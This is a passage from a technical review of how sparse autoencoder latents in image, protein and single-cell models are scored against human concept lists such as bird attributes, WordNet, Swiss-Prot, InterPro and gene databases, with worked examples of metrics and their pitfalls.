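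The OR rule works when an SAE has divided an attribute into separate cases. It fails for the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the method, a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Suppose the stripe latent fires on 250 pictures, the belly latent on 500, and both on 120, including all 100 striped bellies. The stripe latent alone has an F1 of 0.57. Requiring both latents to fire would raise it to 0.91, but accepting either would lower it to 0.27. The greedy procedure would stop after the stripe latent, which already covers every striped belly. The paper's formula for the final score contains an AND, but its algorithm and later tests use OR. A low score may therefore mean that the SAE represents the attribute as a combination of parts that must occur together.

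### Larger dictionaries and chance matches

A larger dictionary can make chance matches much more likely. If a random latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a fairly high F1 for an attribute, the chance that at least one does is 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096.

Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by matching an untrained SAE with random weights to the same lists. Its scores rose steadily with dictionary size for both networks and both lists. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE that is the same size as the trained one. If the trained score rose from 0.35 to 0.42 as the dictionary grew, but the untrained score rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the corrected score would fall from 0.25 to 0.22.

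After this correction, groups of latents still beat single latents in every design. For birds and CLIP, the best group size was 256 latents in one design, 512 in another and 2,048 in a third. All the designs scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors.

The correction does not remove every effect of dictionary size. If 32 latents are active for each picture, the average latent fires on 12.5% of pictures in a dictionary of 256 latents and on 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. The average bird attribute applies to about 10% of pictures, so three average latents from the largest dictionary could cover less than a quarter of its cases. Latents vary widely around these averages, but the limit of three latents may explain part of the decline in large dictionaries.

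### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent that matches "striped belly" may instead respond to a species that usually has one, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while its pose and the background stay the same. In another 2,534 pairs, one kind of object is removed from an everyday scene.

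The researchers visually checked every object pair they kept. For birds, they mainly checked the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. They later inspected a sample of the unflagged bird pairs and rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the bird pairs may be faulty.

For each pair, the test compares the matched group *G* before and after the edit. If *z_i* is 1 when latent *i* fires on the original picture, and *ẑ_i* is 1 when it fires on the edited one, the group's signed response is

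$$\delta = \max_{i\in G}\hat z_i - \max_{i\in G} z_i$$

The response is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The final score, TAPAScore, is the average response to attributes that the edit added minus the average response to those it removed. Suppose 100 edits replace a solid belly with a striped one. If the "striped" group switches on after 30 edits and off after 5, its average is 0.25. If the "solid" group switches off after 20 and on after 10, its average is −0.10. The score is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35, out of a possible 2. For the everyday scenes, where edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

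Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. TAPAScore was almost zero for both controls, and the matching score was clearly lower than for the trained SAEs. Three measures from earlier research were worse at telling trained SAEs from the controls. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating pictures are to one another, barely changed. A second measure showed the difference on everyday scenes but not on birds. A third, which checks whether similar pictures remain similar after passing through the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

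SAEs with higher matching scores did not always have higher TAPAScores. For birds and CLIP, the TopK design's matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, matching scores levelled off between 512 and 1,024 latents, and beyond that the TAPAScores of three of the four designs declined. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively related on birds. On everyday scenes, they were nearly unrelated for groups of latents and negatively related for single latents.

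A latent may match an object's label well without detecting the object itself. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its strongest examples, one of which contained no visible ball. A latent for tennis will match the label well because tennis pictures usually contain balls, but it will probably stay active if an edit removes the ball and leaves the court and the player.

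Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their results for DINOv2 support this less strongly, because the declines were milder and one design responded best to changes in birds when its dictionaries were largest. The bird collection may also be too small for large dictionaries. Two designs reconstructed new bird pictures less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which suggests overfitting.

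The researchers also checked whether groups matched to other attributes stayed the same. These groups changed state in 12% of cases on everyday scenes and 21% on birds. Switches in random directions would cancel out in TAPAScore, so they can't explain a high score. But 21% is a high rate for a test meant to change only one attribute. Some of these switches may come from faulty edits.

The labels caused some of the poor matches. For "striped breast", at least one picture counted as an error did show stripes. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest pictures showed birds with orange feathers on the underside, so the latents matched the colour but not the part of the body. For "purple underparts", none of the top pictures fitted, probably because the collection has very few such birds.

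### Matching latents to a category tree

A flat list of particular kinds of whale has no entry for whales in general, so a latent for the whole group would match each label only partly. A tree of categories solves this problem. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which belong to a larger hierarchy of word meanings called WordNet. For each latent, they found the set of classes *C* on which it fires, and then the smallest category *h* that includes them all. The latent's coverage is the share of that category's classes on which it fires:

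$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

Here *L(h)* is the set of ImageNet classes in category *h*. Despite its name, this measure describes one latent, whereas coverage in the board-game work describes a whole list.

A latent that fires on every kind of whale in ImageNet and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on one kind of shark, the smallest category containing all its classes becomes far larger, and its coverage might fall to 0.01. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalizes a single exception heavily. A latent that fires on only one class automatically scores 1, which is too high.

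Of the 491,520 latents in SAEs trained on all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 had a coverage above 0.99. Only 6 of the same number of random directions did, and none of the network's 61,440 original activations did. Ninety latents in layer 36 each perfectly covered a group of several classes, such as woodwind instruments or warships. The comparison with random directions shows that these matches come from training. But the 479 latents are only about 0.1% of the total, so the category tree describes a very small part of what the SAEs contain.

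### Comparing a model's confusions with a human tree

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) compared a model with a category tree without looking at the model's internal features. They assumed that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar. For example, a model that has learned the category "tree" should mistake an oak for a maple more often than for a motorcycle.

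For each picture, they place the model's probability for every class at the bottom of the human tree and add the probabilities together on the way up. The probability of "flower" is the sum of those for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. They then measure the model's uncertainty at each level by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k v_k \log v_k$$

where *v_k* is the probability of category *k*. Entropy is zero when all the probability is in one category and increases as it spreads out. The fall in entropy from one level to the next, which they call abstraction match, measures how much of the uncertainty the human category accounts for.

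Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. If all three are kinds of tree, they merge into one category a level up and the entropy falls to zero, so the category accounts for all of the uncertainty. If they belong to three unrelated categories, the entropy doesn't change. If they are shark (60%), whale and dolphin, the result depends on which list of categories is used. A category of large sea animals would remove all of the entropy. A biological tree puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, which leaves a 60–40 split and removes only 29% of the entropy.

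Boggust and colleagues tested a small image classifier that was 67.7% accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. The dataset's category tree has 100 classes, grouped into 20 categories under a single root. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, the category "people" accounted for 74% of the classifier's uncertainty. An arbitrary category would explain far less, since a random group of five classes would include any particular alternative only 4% of the time.

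Most of the classifier's mistakes did not fit the tree. It was confident in one class or one higher category in nearly half of all its decisions, but in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four separate categories. Boggust and colleagues suggest that it had learned visual similarities, such as colour, instead of the biological and practical distinctions in the tree.

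The researchers blame some of the mismatches on the tree. CIFAR-100 gives every category five classes, so its vehicles are split into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" with no clear principle behind the division. The researchers would let users redraw the categories if only visual similarity matters. This is sensible when the tree is used to describe the model, but a tree redrawn to fit a model can no longer be used to test it.

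Another of their cases shows how a mismatch can improve the list. Medical experts compared the diagnostic codes in a set of hospital records with the official hierarchy of diseases, and were concerned by how often codes for "other and unspecified" conditions appeared. The World Health Organization had already made its codes more specific in the next version of the hierarchy.

The method depends on the model being uncertain, so it reveals little about a model that is confident and right. It also can't show whether the network represents a category such as "people" anywhere inside it.

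### Judging a hierarchy without a human tree

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) derived seven requirements that any hierarchy of general and specific concepts should meet, instead of using a fixed tree. The table applies them to a general latent for "tennis" (the parent) and more specific latents such as "tennis racket" (its children).

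| Requirement | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent represents |
| Abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
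| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one child usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger when its most active child is stronger |

The researchers trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder, mostly with 6,144 latents, on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image representations of a Gemma 4 model. One kind has a hierarchy built into its design. For the others, the researchers constructed a hierarchy using 500,000 images. They made one latent the parent of another if it was active in about 90% of the cases where the child was active, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then removed very small groups and latents with too many children, and tested the result on other images.

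Most of the hierarchies were shallow. For CLIP, an ordinary TopK SAE produced a hierarchy of about 2,120 latents, only 80 of them at the third level or deeper. A Matryoshka SAE, trained to reconstruct its input with several different numbers of active latents, produced one of 3,341 latents, with 1,147 at the third level or deeper. In one example, it divided birds into kinds, and chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. But for about 1,700 of its latents, more than half of the pictures that activated either the latent or a sibling activated both, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates.

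Absorption was the main problem. In the familiar "hard" form, the parent does not fire at all when the child does. Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form, in which both fire but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. In the ordinary TopK SAE, parents were often weaker than their children, and the two strengths were poorly correlated. The correlation was positive on average for every kind of SAE, but each had many families in which it was negative. One possible reason is that the child's direction already contains part of the parent's, as with the latent for "short" that also carried "starts with S".

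The test probably underestimates hard absorption, because a parent that is missing in much more than 10% of a child's cases loses its link to that child. The worst examples therefore never enter the hierarchy. The rule for building the hierarchy in effect enforces one of the seven requirements before the test is run.

The design with a built-in hierarchy avoided this difficulty, and its parent and child features were active together, as intended. But the children were usually no more specific than their parents. In one case, the parent represented kitchens and living rooms, while the pictures that most activated one of its children had nothing obvious in common.

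### The human assumptions that remain

Human concepts can still affect a test after the hand-coded list is removed. Grandien and colleagues measure similarity with an image network's vectors, and CLIP learned its vectors partly from human language. One hierarchy for CLIP had a parent for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables as its children. These look different, but English uses the word "pool" for two of them. A similarity score from CLIP can't show that this grouping is an accident of English, because the shared word also leads CLIP to place the pictures close together.

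The test for abstractness also relies on a proxy. It treats a latent as more specific when the pictures that activate it are more alike, as measured by the monosemanticity score. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, this score barely distinguished trained SAEs from random activations. They averaged it over whole dictionaries, however, so it could still be useful for comparing a parent with its child. Grandien and colleagues checked this on the ImageNet tree, and the more specific category scored higher in 94% of pairs. But their check used perfect class labels instead of real latents, which also fire on unrelated pictures and would therefore look more abstract than they are.

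In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe an SAE latent from captions of small parts of pictures, then use the description to predict how strongly the latent would respond to other pictures. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and real activations. Across 27 combinations of SAE design, image network and picture collection, this score was not strongly related to monosemanticity or to any of the usual measures of an SAE's structure. In a small survey using 14 pictures, the language model's scores correlated moderately with people's scores (0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The method needs no list of concepts, but it can detect only what the captions mention, and most of the descriptions were rather generic.

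The requirements about strength assume that an activation measures the evidence for a concept, but an SAE is trained to make it measure how much of a direction is needed to reconstruct the input. A child could be stronger than its parent just because its direction accounts for more of the input. Grandien and colleagues also note that a stronger child can be reasonable on their own interpretation, since a network may have more evidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect a parent to be stronger only on average.

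*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that the usual absorption rate takes a human label, such as "starts with S", as the parent. It examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found that none was a true child of the general latent. This partly follows from the definition, because an absorbing latent fires where the general one does not. The paper describes the two as overlapping concepts, with the SAE using the more specific one where they overlap. On this view, the general latent has a gap only if someone expects it to cover every word that starts with S.

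A hierarchy also treats category membership as yes or no. Boggust and colleagues note that people don't always do this. They consider a schnauzer a better example of a dog than a wolf is, even where a formal definition includes both. If a latent for dogs responds weakly to wolves, a threshold at zero counts the wolf as a full member and a higher threshold may exclude it, but neither records partial membership.

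## Protein and cell models tested against biological databases

Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do, and researchers can use the resulting databases as concept lists without labeling anything for the test. The biologists also wrote the entries without neural networks in mind. Unlike the rules of chess, though, the databases are incomplete, so a latent that correctly detects a feature of a protein can still be scored as an error.

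A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Each position in the chain is called a residue. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. Protein language models learn from these strings alone. Meta trained one family of them, ESM-2, to predict hidden residues, which made up about 15% of each sequence.

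### Swiss-Prot as a concept list

Swiss-Prot is the part of the protein database UniProt that experts curate by hand, using experiments and published research. They mark where a protein has particular properties. Some marks cover one residue, such as an active site, which takes part directly in the protein's chemical reaction. Others cover a domain, a distinct structural or functional unit that can be hundreds of residues long.

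In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) turned these marks into yes-or-no labels for every residue in 50,000 proteins. They used half of the proteins to match latents to concepts and the other half to test the matches. After dropping rare concepts, they had 433, including helices, zinc fingers, binding sites and the signal peptides that direct a protein to its place in the cell. They left out some kinds of mark, such as those for segments that cross a cell membrane.

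The network was the smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 activations per residue in each layer. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with 10,240 latents each and kept the one whose best latents matched Swiss-Prot annotations most closely. They therefore used Swiss-Prot both to choose the SAEs and to test them, but the final scores come from proteins that were not used to make the choice.

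### Recall for whole domains

Latents often fire on a much smaller part of a protein than the database marks. Latent 7653 fires on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision was perfect on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the latent's recall was only 0.011. Its F1 would be about 0.02, although it identifies the domain every time.

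Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue and recall by domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct residues}}{\text{residues on which the latent fires}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

They combine the two into F1 as usual. Latent 7653 now has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1.

Under this rule, a latent can easily get high recall on long domains. One that fired at random on 1% of residues would hit at least one residue of a 300-residue domain 95% of the time. Its precision would still be poor unless the domain were very common, so for long domains the score depends almost entirely on precision.

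The rule also removes the penalty for feature splitting. Ten latents that each fire on a different part of the same domain can all score 1. This is useful for naming latents, but a perfect score doesn't show that a latent represents the whole domain.

### Latents, neurons and a shuffled network

A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on both halves of the data. The table gives the highest counts that Simon and Zou found in any layer. The neurons are ESM-2's original activations.

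| Candidate features | Number per layer | Number that match a concept | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, trained ESM-2 | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons, trained ESM-2 | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Latents, shuffled ESM-2 | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The counts of 2,548 latents and 46 neurons are hard to compare directly because there are 32 times as many latents as neurons. The counts represent 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts is better evidence that the SAE found something individual neurons do not show, although having more candidates can raise that number too. The test may also have been slightly unfair to neurons, because it counted a neuron as firing only when its value was high, so a neuron that signalled a concept with a low value could not match.

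As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new latents matched a biological concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. Each residue enters the network as a token for its type, and the shuffled network evidently keeps the types distinguishable. Recognising a binding site or domain requires information about the surrounding sequence, which the shuffled network doesn't combine usefully.

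This control separates ESM-2 from the shuffled network much more clearly than most random controls did for language models. The separation also depends on the concept list, because the shuffled network would have scored some matches if the list had included the 20 amino acids. Since the SAEs trained normally in both cases, the control shows that ESM-2 learned something relevant, but not how much the SAE's own directions contribute.

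A latent's label can also be too narrow even when its F1 is above 0.5. Three latents with similar directions matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria. One had an F1 of 0.998 and was specific to these receptors. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, fired on beta barrels in general, so their label covers only one kind of the beta barrels they detect.

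Simon and Zou tested whether some latents affect ESM-2's predictions, using a pattern simple enough to measure. In collagen, every third residue is a glycine, and three latents fired on this pattern. They raised these latents at one glycine in a short sequence and hid the residue three positions later. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Raising latents that detect any glycine had no such effect. The collagen latents therefore affect how the network continues the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether latents that match binding sites or domains also affect its predictions.

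### Model size and training

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same scoring rule and a list of 476 concepts to compare the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. They trained two SAE designs on each network, always with 20,480 latents and about 100 active per residue. The table shows how many concepts had a matching latent, for the whole list and for its main types.

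| Type of concept | On the list | 3 billion, Matryoshka | 3 billion, TopK | 8 million, Matryoshka | 8 million, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole list | 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |

Both networks had the same number of latents, so the improvement can't be explained by a larger choice of candidates. Domains account for about 89% of the additional matches in both designs. Most short motifs had no matching latent even in the larger network. Earlier research that Parsan and colleagues discuss suggests that protein language models work mainly by storing patterns of residues that evolved together. A larger network can store more of these patterns, which would help it recognise more families of domains. The lenient recall for long domains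 may also contribute.

The totals do not measure how many concepts each network has learned. Simon and Zou had matched 143 of 433 concepts in the same 8-million-parameter network, compared with 72 or 95 of 476 here. The two studies used similar lists but trained their SAEs differently, and only one is known to have chosen them by how well they matched Swiss-Prot.

Training can also change which concepts have a latent. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught a chat model to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. The model receives its proteins as activations from another protein language model, ESM-C. They trained SAEs on both models and compared the SAEs' latents with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, such as families and enzyme classes. They labeled a latent only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained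 dictionary did.

By this rule, 21.3% of ESM-C's latents had a label, compared with 13.7% for the fully trained RumiFold and 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. But RumiFold had a dedicated latent for 19 of 69 active-site concepts, against 7 for ESM-C, and for 35 of 141 binding-site concepts, against 17. ESM-C covered fewer of these functional sites because many of its labelled latents detect protein families.

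### Correct latents that look wrong

When a residue has no annotation for a property in Swiss-Prot, the residue may lack that property, or nobody may have recorded it. The usual scoring treats both cases as negatives.

Suppose 100 proteins contain a certain motif, but the database marks it in only 70. Latent A fires on 90 of the 100, including 63 of the marked ones, and on 5 proteins without the motif. Latent B fires on the same 63 marked proteins, on none of the 30 the database missed, and on 2 proteins without the motif. For simplicity, the table counts whole proteins.

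| Latent | Precision, database | Recall, database | F1, database | F1, real motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Latent A is better, but its 27 correct detections of unmarked proteins count as false alarms, so it looks worse than Latent B, which misses exactly the proteins that the curators missed. This could easily happen in practice if the unmarked proteins are unusual members of their family, which are harder for both people and networks to recognise.

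Lu and colleagues describe their label scores as lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a negative. This is true for precision, since adding a missing annotation can only turn a false positive into a true positive. It is not always true for recall or F1, and latent B is a counterexample.

Simon and Zou found real cases that resemble latent A's. Latent 939 fires on one residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the motif marked in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the sequence around the residue where the latent fired closely resembled the marked motifs, so they checked InterPro, which combines annotations from several databases, and found a Nudix motif listed for that protein. They used another latent in the same way to find a protein with a peptidase S1 domain that was unmarked in Swiss-Prot but listed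 in InterPro.

These checks are useful but limited. InterPro confirmed that the motif or domain was somewhere in the protein, but only the latent and the resemblance support its exact position. InterPro is also a database, so its agreement shows only that Swiss-Prot lacked something already recorded elsewhere. For a third latent, the researchers used the marked binding sites of one enzyme to propose sites for sugar-carrying molecules and magnesium in related enzymes. No database contained those sites, and the researchers say further work is needed to validate them.

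Simon and Zou write that false positives often indicate missing annotations, but a few examples can't show how often. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of false positives. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) at least made the search for missing annotations systematic. It compared latents with more than 20 sources of annotation and aligned the local structures of the regions where each latent fired. This automatically identified at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures.

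Unmatched proteins can also look more novel than they are. Biologists can't assign a function to roughly half of the genes in a typical phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes using a protein language model to search for phage proteins that were new to science. The usual annotation methods had simply missed most of the candidates.

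Another method is to change the protein and see which residues the network relies on. Lu and colleagues did this without SAEs, on enzymes that had no active-site mark in UniProt. They removed one residue at a time from RumiFold's input and measured how far its prediction of enzyme activity fell. In four of twelve case studies, one residue had most of the effect, and it was the one expected from the known mechanism of the enzyme's family. In four others, the residue with the most effect was not the known catalytic one. A large effect therefore suggests where to look for an active site but does not prove that one is there.

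### Adding a list of shapes

Many latents that match no database entry may respond to the protein's shape. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested this on the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, using new SAEs with 10,240 latents. For each residue, they described a 21-residue stretch of the protein's predicted structure with 44 numbers, including measures of how the chain bends and twists, how many other residues are close by, and roughly which amino acids are present.

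For each latent, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the latent fires. They then shuffled the latent's active positions within each protein 100 times and scored the classifier against the shuffled positions. If the real score was significantly higher, the latent counted as annotated. They applied the same kind of test to InterPro's marks, to short sequence patterns and to position in the chain.

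| Source of annotation | Latents annotated, layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro marks on residues | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Position in the chain | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| Sequence patterns | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| Local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |

In layer 4, adding geometry to the database reduces the share of latents without an annotation from 39% to at most 7%. But a significant match can be very weak. Geometric matches were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. A random classifier would score about 0.01 here, because latents fire on only about 1% of residues. In layer 4, 82% of the geometric matches scored below 0.3. If a match had to reach 0.3, about 17% of the latents in that layer would have a geometric match, instead of 93%.

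The threshold matters as much as the list. Under a significance test, 61% of the latents in layer 4 match InterPro annotations, while fewer than 20% of InterPLM's latents matched Swiss-Prot annotations when F1 had to exceed 0.5. The SAEs and databases also differ, so these figures do not measure how much more InterPro contains.

The geometry in the second list was more informative where it separated latents that had the same database label. Four latents in layer 4 all matched the InterPro domain "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase". In one protein, they fired on different helices or on the connections between helices, and the classifiers predicted all four well. In proteins that activated more than one of these latents, they usually fired on completely separate residues.

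The structures came from AlphaFold, another neural network trained on proteins. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the test circular, since both networks may have learned the same regularities. They also checked a small set of structures determined by experiment. In a separate test, they gradually removed one latent from ESM-2, and the network's predictions of which residues touch changed steadily. This is better evidence that some of these latents matter to ESM-2 itself, because the test does not use AlphaFold's structures as the prediction target.

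### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe a latent that has no close match on any list. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a latent to different degrees, then had it predict how strongly the latent would respond to other proteins. For 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. How closely a latent matched Swiss-Prot correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well its description predicted activations. One description identified a spiral structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot does not mark.

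However, Claude still relied on the database, since it received Swiss-Prot's text about each protein's name, family and function. Its good predictions show that this text contains useful information missing from the 433 concepts. Claude also predicted only each protein's highest activation, so a good score doesn't confirm where in the protein the latent fires.

This approach has now been applied to whole SAE dictionaries. *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for ESMC, a newer family of protein language models from the research organisation Biohub. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 latents in one of these SAEs. The agents put 3,096 latents under structural motifs, 2,984 under binding sites and 1,938 under membrane association, a category that InterPLM's list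 mostly lacked.

As with image units, a plausible description of a latent does not prove that anyone understands it. Biohub says its agents connect the latents with known biology from protein databases. The descriptions therefore use the old lists in a new way, and a latent for something unknown to biologists will probably be named after the nearest known thing.

Hu and colleagues used these latents to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier given only the list of the 64 most active latents in each protein chose the right class 79% of the time. Adding the strengths of the latents raised this to 86%. A classifier that used short pieces of the amino acid sequence was right 57% of the time, and BLASTp, a standard search for similar known proteins, was right 80% of the time. The latents contain information about enzyme function, but the classifier did not use their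 names. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the network's original activations, the baseline that SAEs usually failed to beat on text.

The number of latents in an SAE affects which human concepts they match. In Biohub's example, a small SAE has one latent for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The larger SAE would then score better against a list that contains only zinc fingers, and the smaller one against a list that contains only metal-binding sites.

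Researchers can also force the latents to fit the list. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reserve some latents for named concepts and leave the rest for unknown ones. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises wrong predictions of the database labels, and the third penalises violations of rules such as one function being a special case of another. The reserved latents matched their concepts better than the latents of ordinary SAEs did. This is useful for detecting or steering a known property, but a match no longer shows that an SAE would have found that concept from the network's activations alone.

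### Gene databases and single-cell models

Most cells in a body contain the same genes but use them to different degrees. Geneformer and scGPT are networks that each learned from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million single cells. They receive a list of a cell's active genes, whereas ESM-2 receives a string of amino acids. Geneformer gets the genes in order of activity, while scGPT gets them with their measured activity levels.

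In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (March 2026), Kendiukhov trained an SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which produced 82,525 and 24,527 active latents respectively. For each latent, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most had an unusually large overlap with gene sets from five databases. Three of the databases group genes by biological process or pathway. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST lists which transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) control which genes.

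If the network covers 10,000 genes and a pathway contains 200 of them, 20 genes picked at random would include 0.4 from the pathway on average. The chance of five or more is roughly 1 in 25,000, so an overlap of five would usually be significant, even after correcting for the many gene sets tested. The other 15 genes could be unrelated to the pathway, so this test is less demanding than requiring an F1 above 0.5.

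By this test, 52.4% of Geneformer's latents and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one gene set. The share in Geneformer was highest in the first layers, at 57% to 59%, and fell to 45% in the middle layers. One latent in the first layer activated on genes for cell division, and another on genes for copying and repairing DNA.

Some of these matches also show up in Geneformer's predictions. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated latents one at a time, the median effect was 2.36 times as large on genes in the matching set as on other genes. A test on scGPT found no difference, but it gave every gene the same activity because the original values were no longer available.

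The unmatched latents are harder to judge. Nearly all of them tended to be active together with matched latents, but this is weak evidence that they represent related biology. Each layer of Geneformer had only 6 to 12 groups of latents that tended to be active together, and these groups contained at least 96% of the dictionary. Almost any latent would therefore share a group with a matched one, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

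### Switching off a regulator

A gene set records which genes belong together, but not which gene controls the others. To test for control, Kendiukhov used cells in which other researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 altered cells through Geneformer and found the latents whose activations differed clearly from those in normal cells. If Geneformer represents which genes a transcription factor controls, the latents that change should be associated with those genes.

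Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases. This is not very surprising, since the altered activity is part of Geneformer's input. But the latents that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success.

The SAE had learned from a single line of cancer cells, which might contain too little variety. Kendiukhov therefore trained another SAE on a mixture of these cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. It succeeded for 5 of the 48 factors, up from 3, but none of the earlier 3 were among them, so the small improvement could easily be chance.

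Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer's representations, not in the SAE. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the low score, because the second SAE had different training data but the same design, and either SAE could have lost information that the activations contain, as SAEs often did in the board games. A probe trained to predict regulatory targets from the original activations would test this more directly. TRRUST is also incomplete, so a latent that responded to a real but unlisted target would count as a failure. However, on average fewer than three latents responded to each altered gene, so there can be few such cases.

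The two results may differ because genes in the same pathway are often active in the same cells. A network that learns which genes are active together can therefore form a latent that closely matches a textbook pathway without representing what would happen if one of the genes were switched off. Even a match with a transcription factor's targets in TRRUST could arise this way, because genes under common control also tend to be active together. Matching latents to gene sets can't distinguish a network that has learned the mechanism from one that has learned only its usual results.

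## Using a learned model to find concepts missing from a hand-built list

Some mismatches in earlier tests revealed limitations of the hand-built lists, such as AlphaZero's disagreement with Stockfish when a queen could be taken, or the protein motifs that Swiss-Prot had missed. Researchers found these by examining individual errors. Two other methods look for gaps systematically. One, from particle physics, searches thousands of candidate formulas for one that the list lacks. The other, called concept frustration, looks for signs that a hidden concept disturbs the relationships among the listed ones.

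### Jets and observables

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons fly out and turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. A W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, often decays into two quarks. If the boson is moving fast enough, the two quarks' sprays overlap and look like a single jet with two dense clusters, called prongs. An ordinary jet from one quark or gluon usually has one prong.

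Physicists tell the two kinds apart with observables, formulas that turn the measurements of a jet into one number. The simplest is the jet's mass, which for W jets is close to the mass of the W boson. Others measure how closely the spread of energy within the jet matches a two-pronged pattern. Physicists have spent decades refining these hand-coded features.

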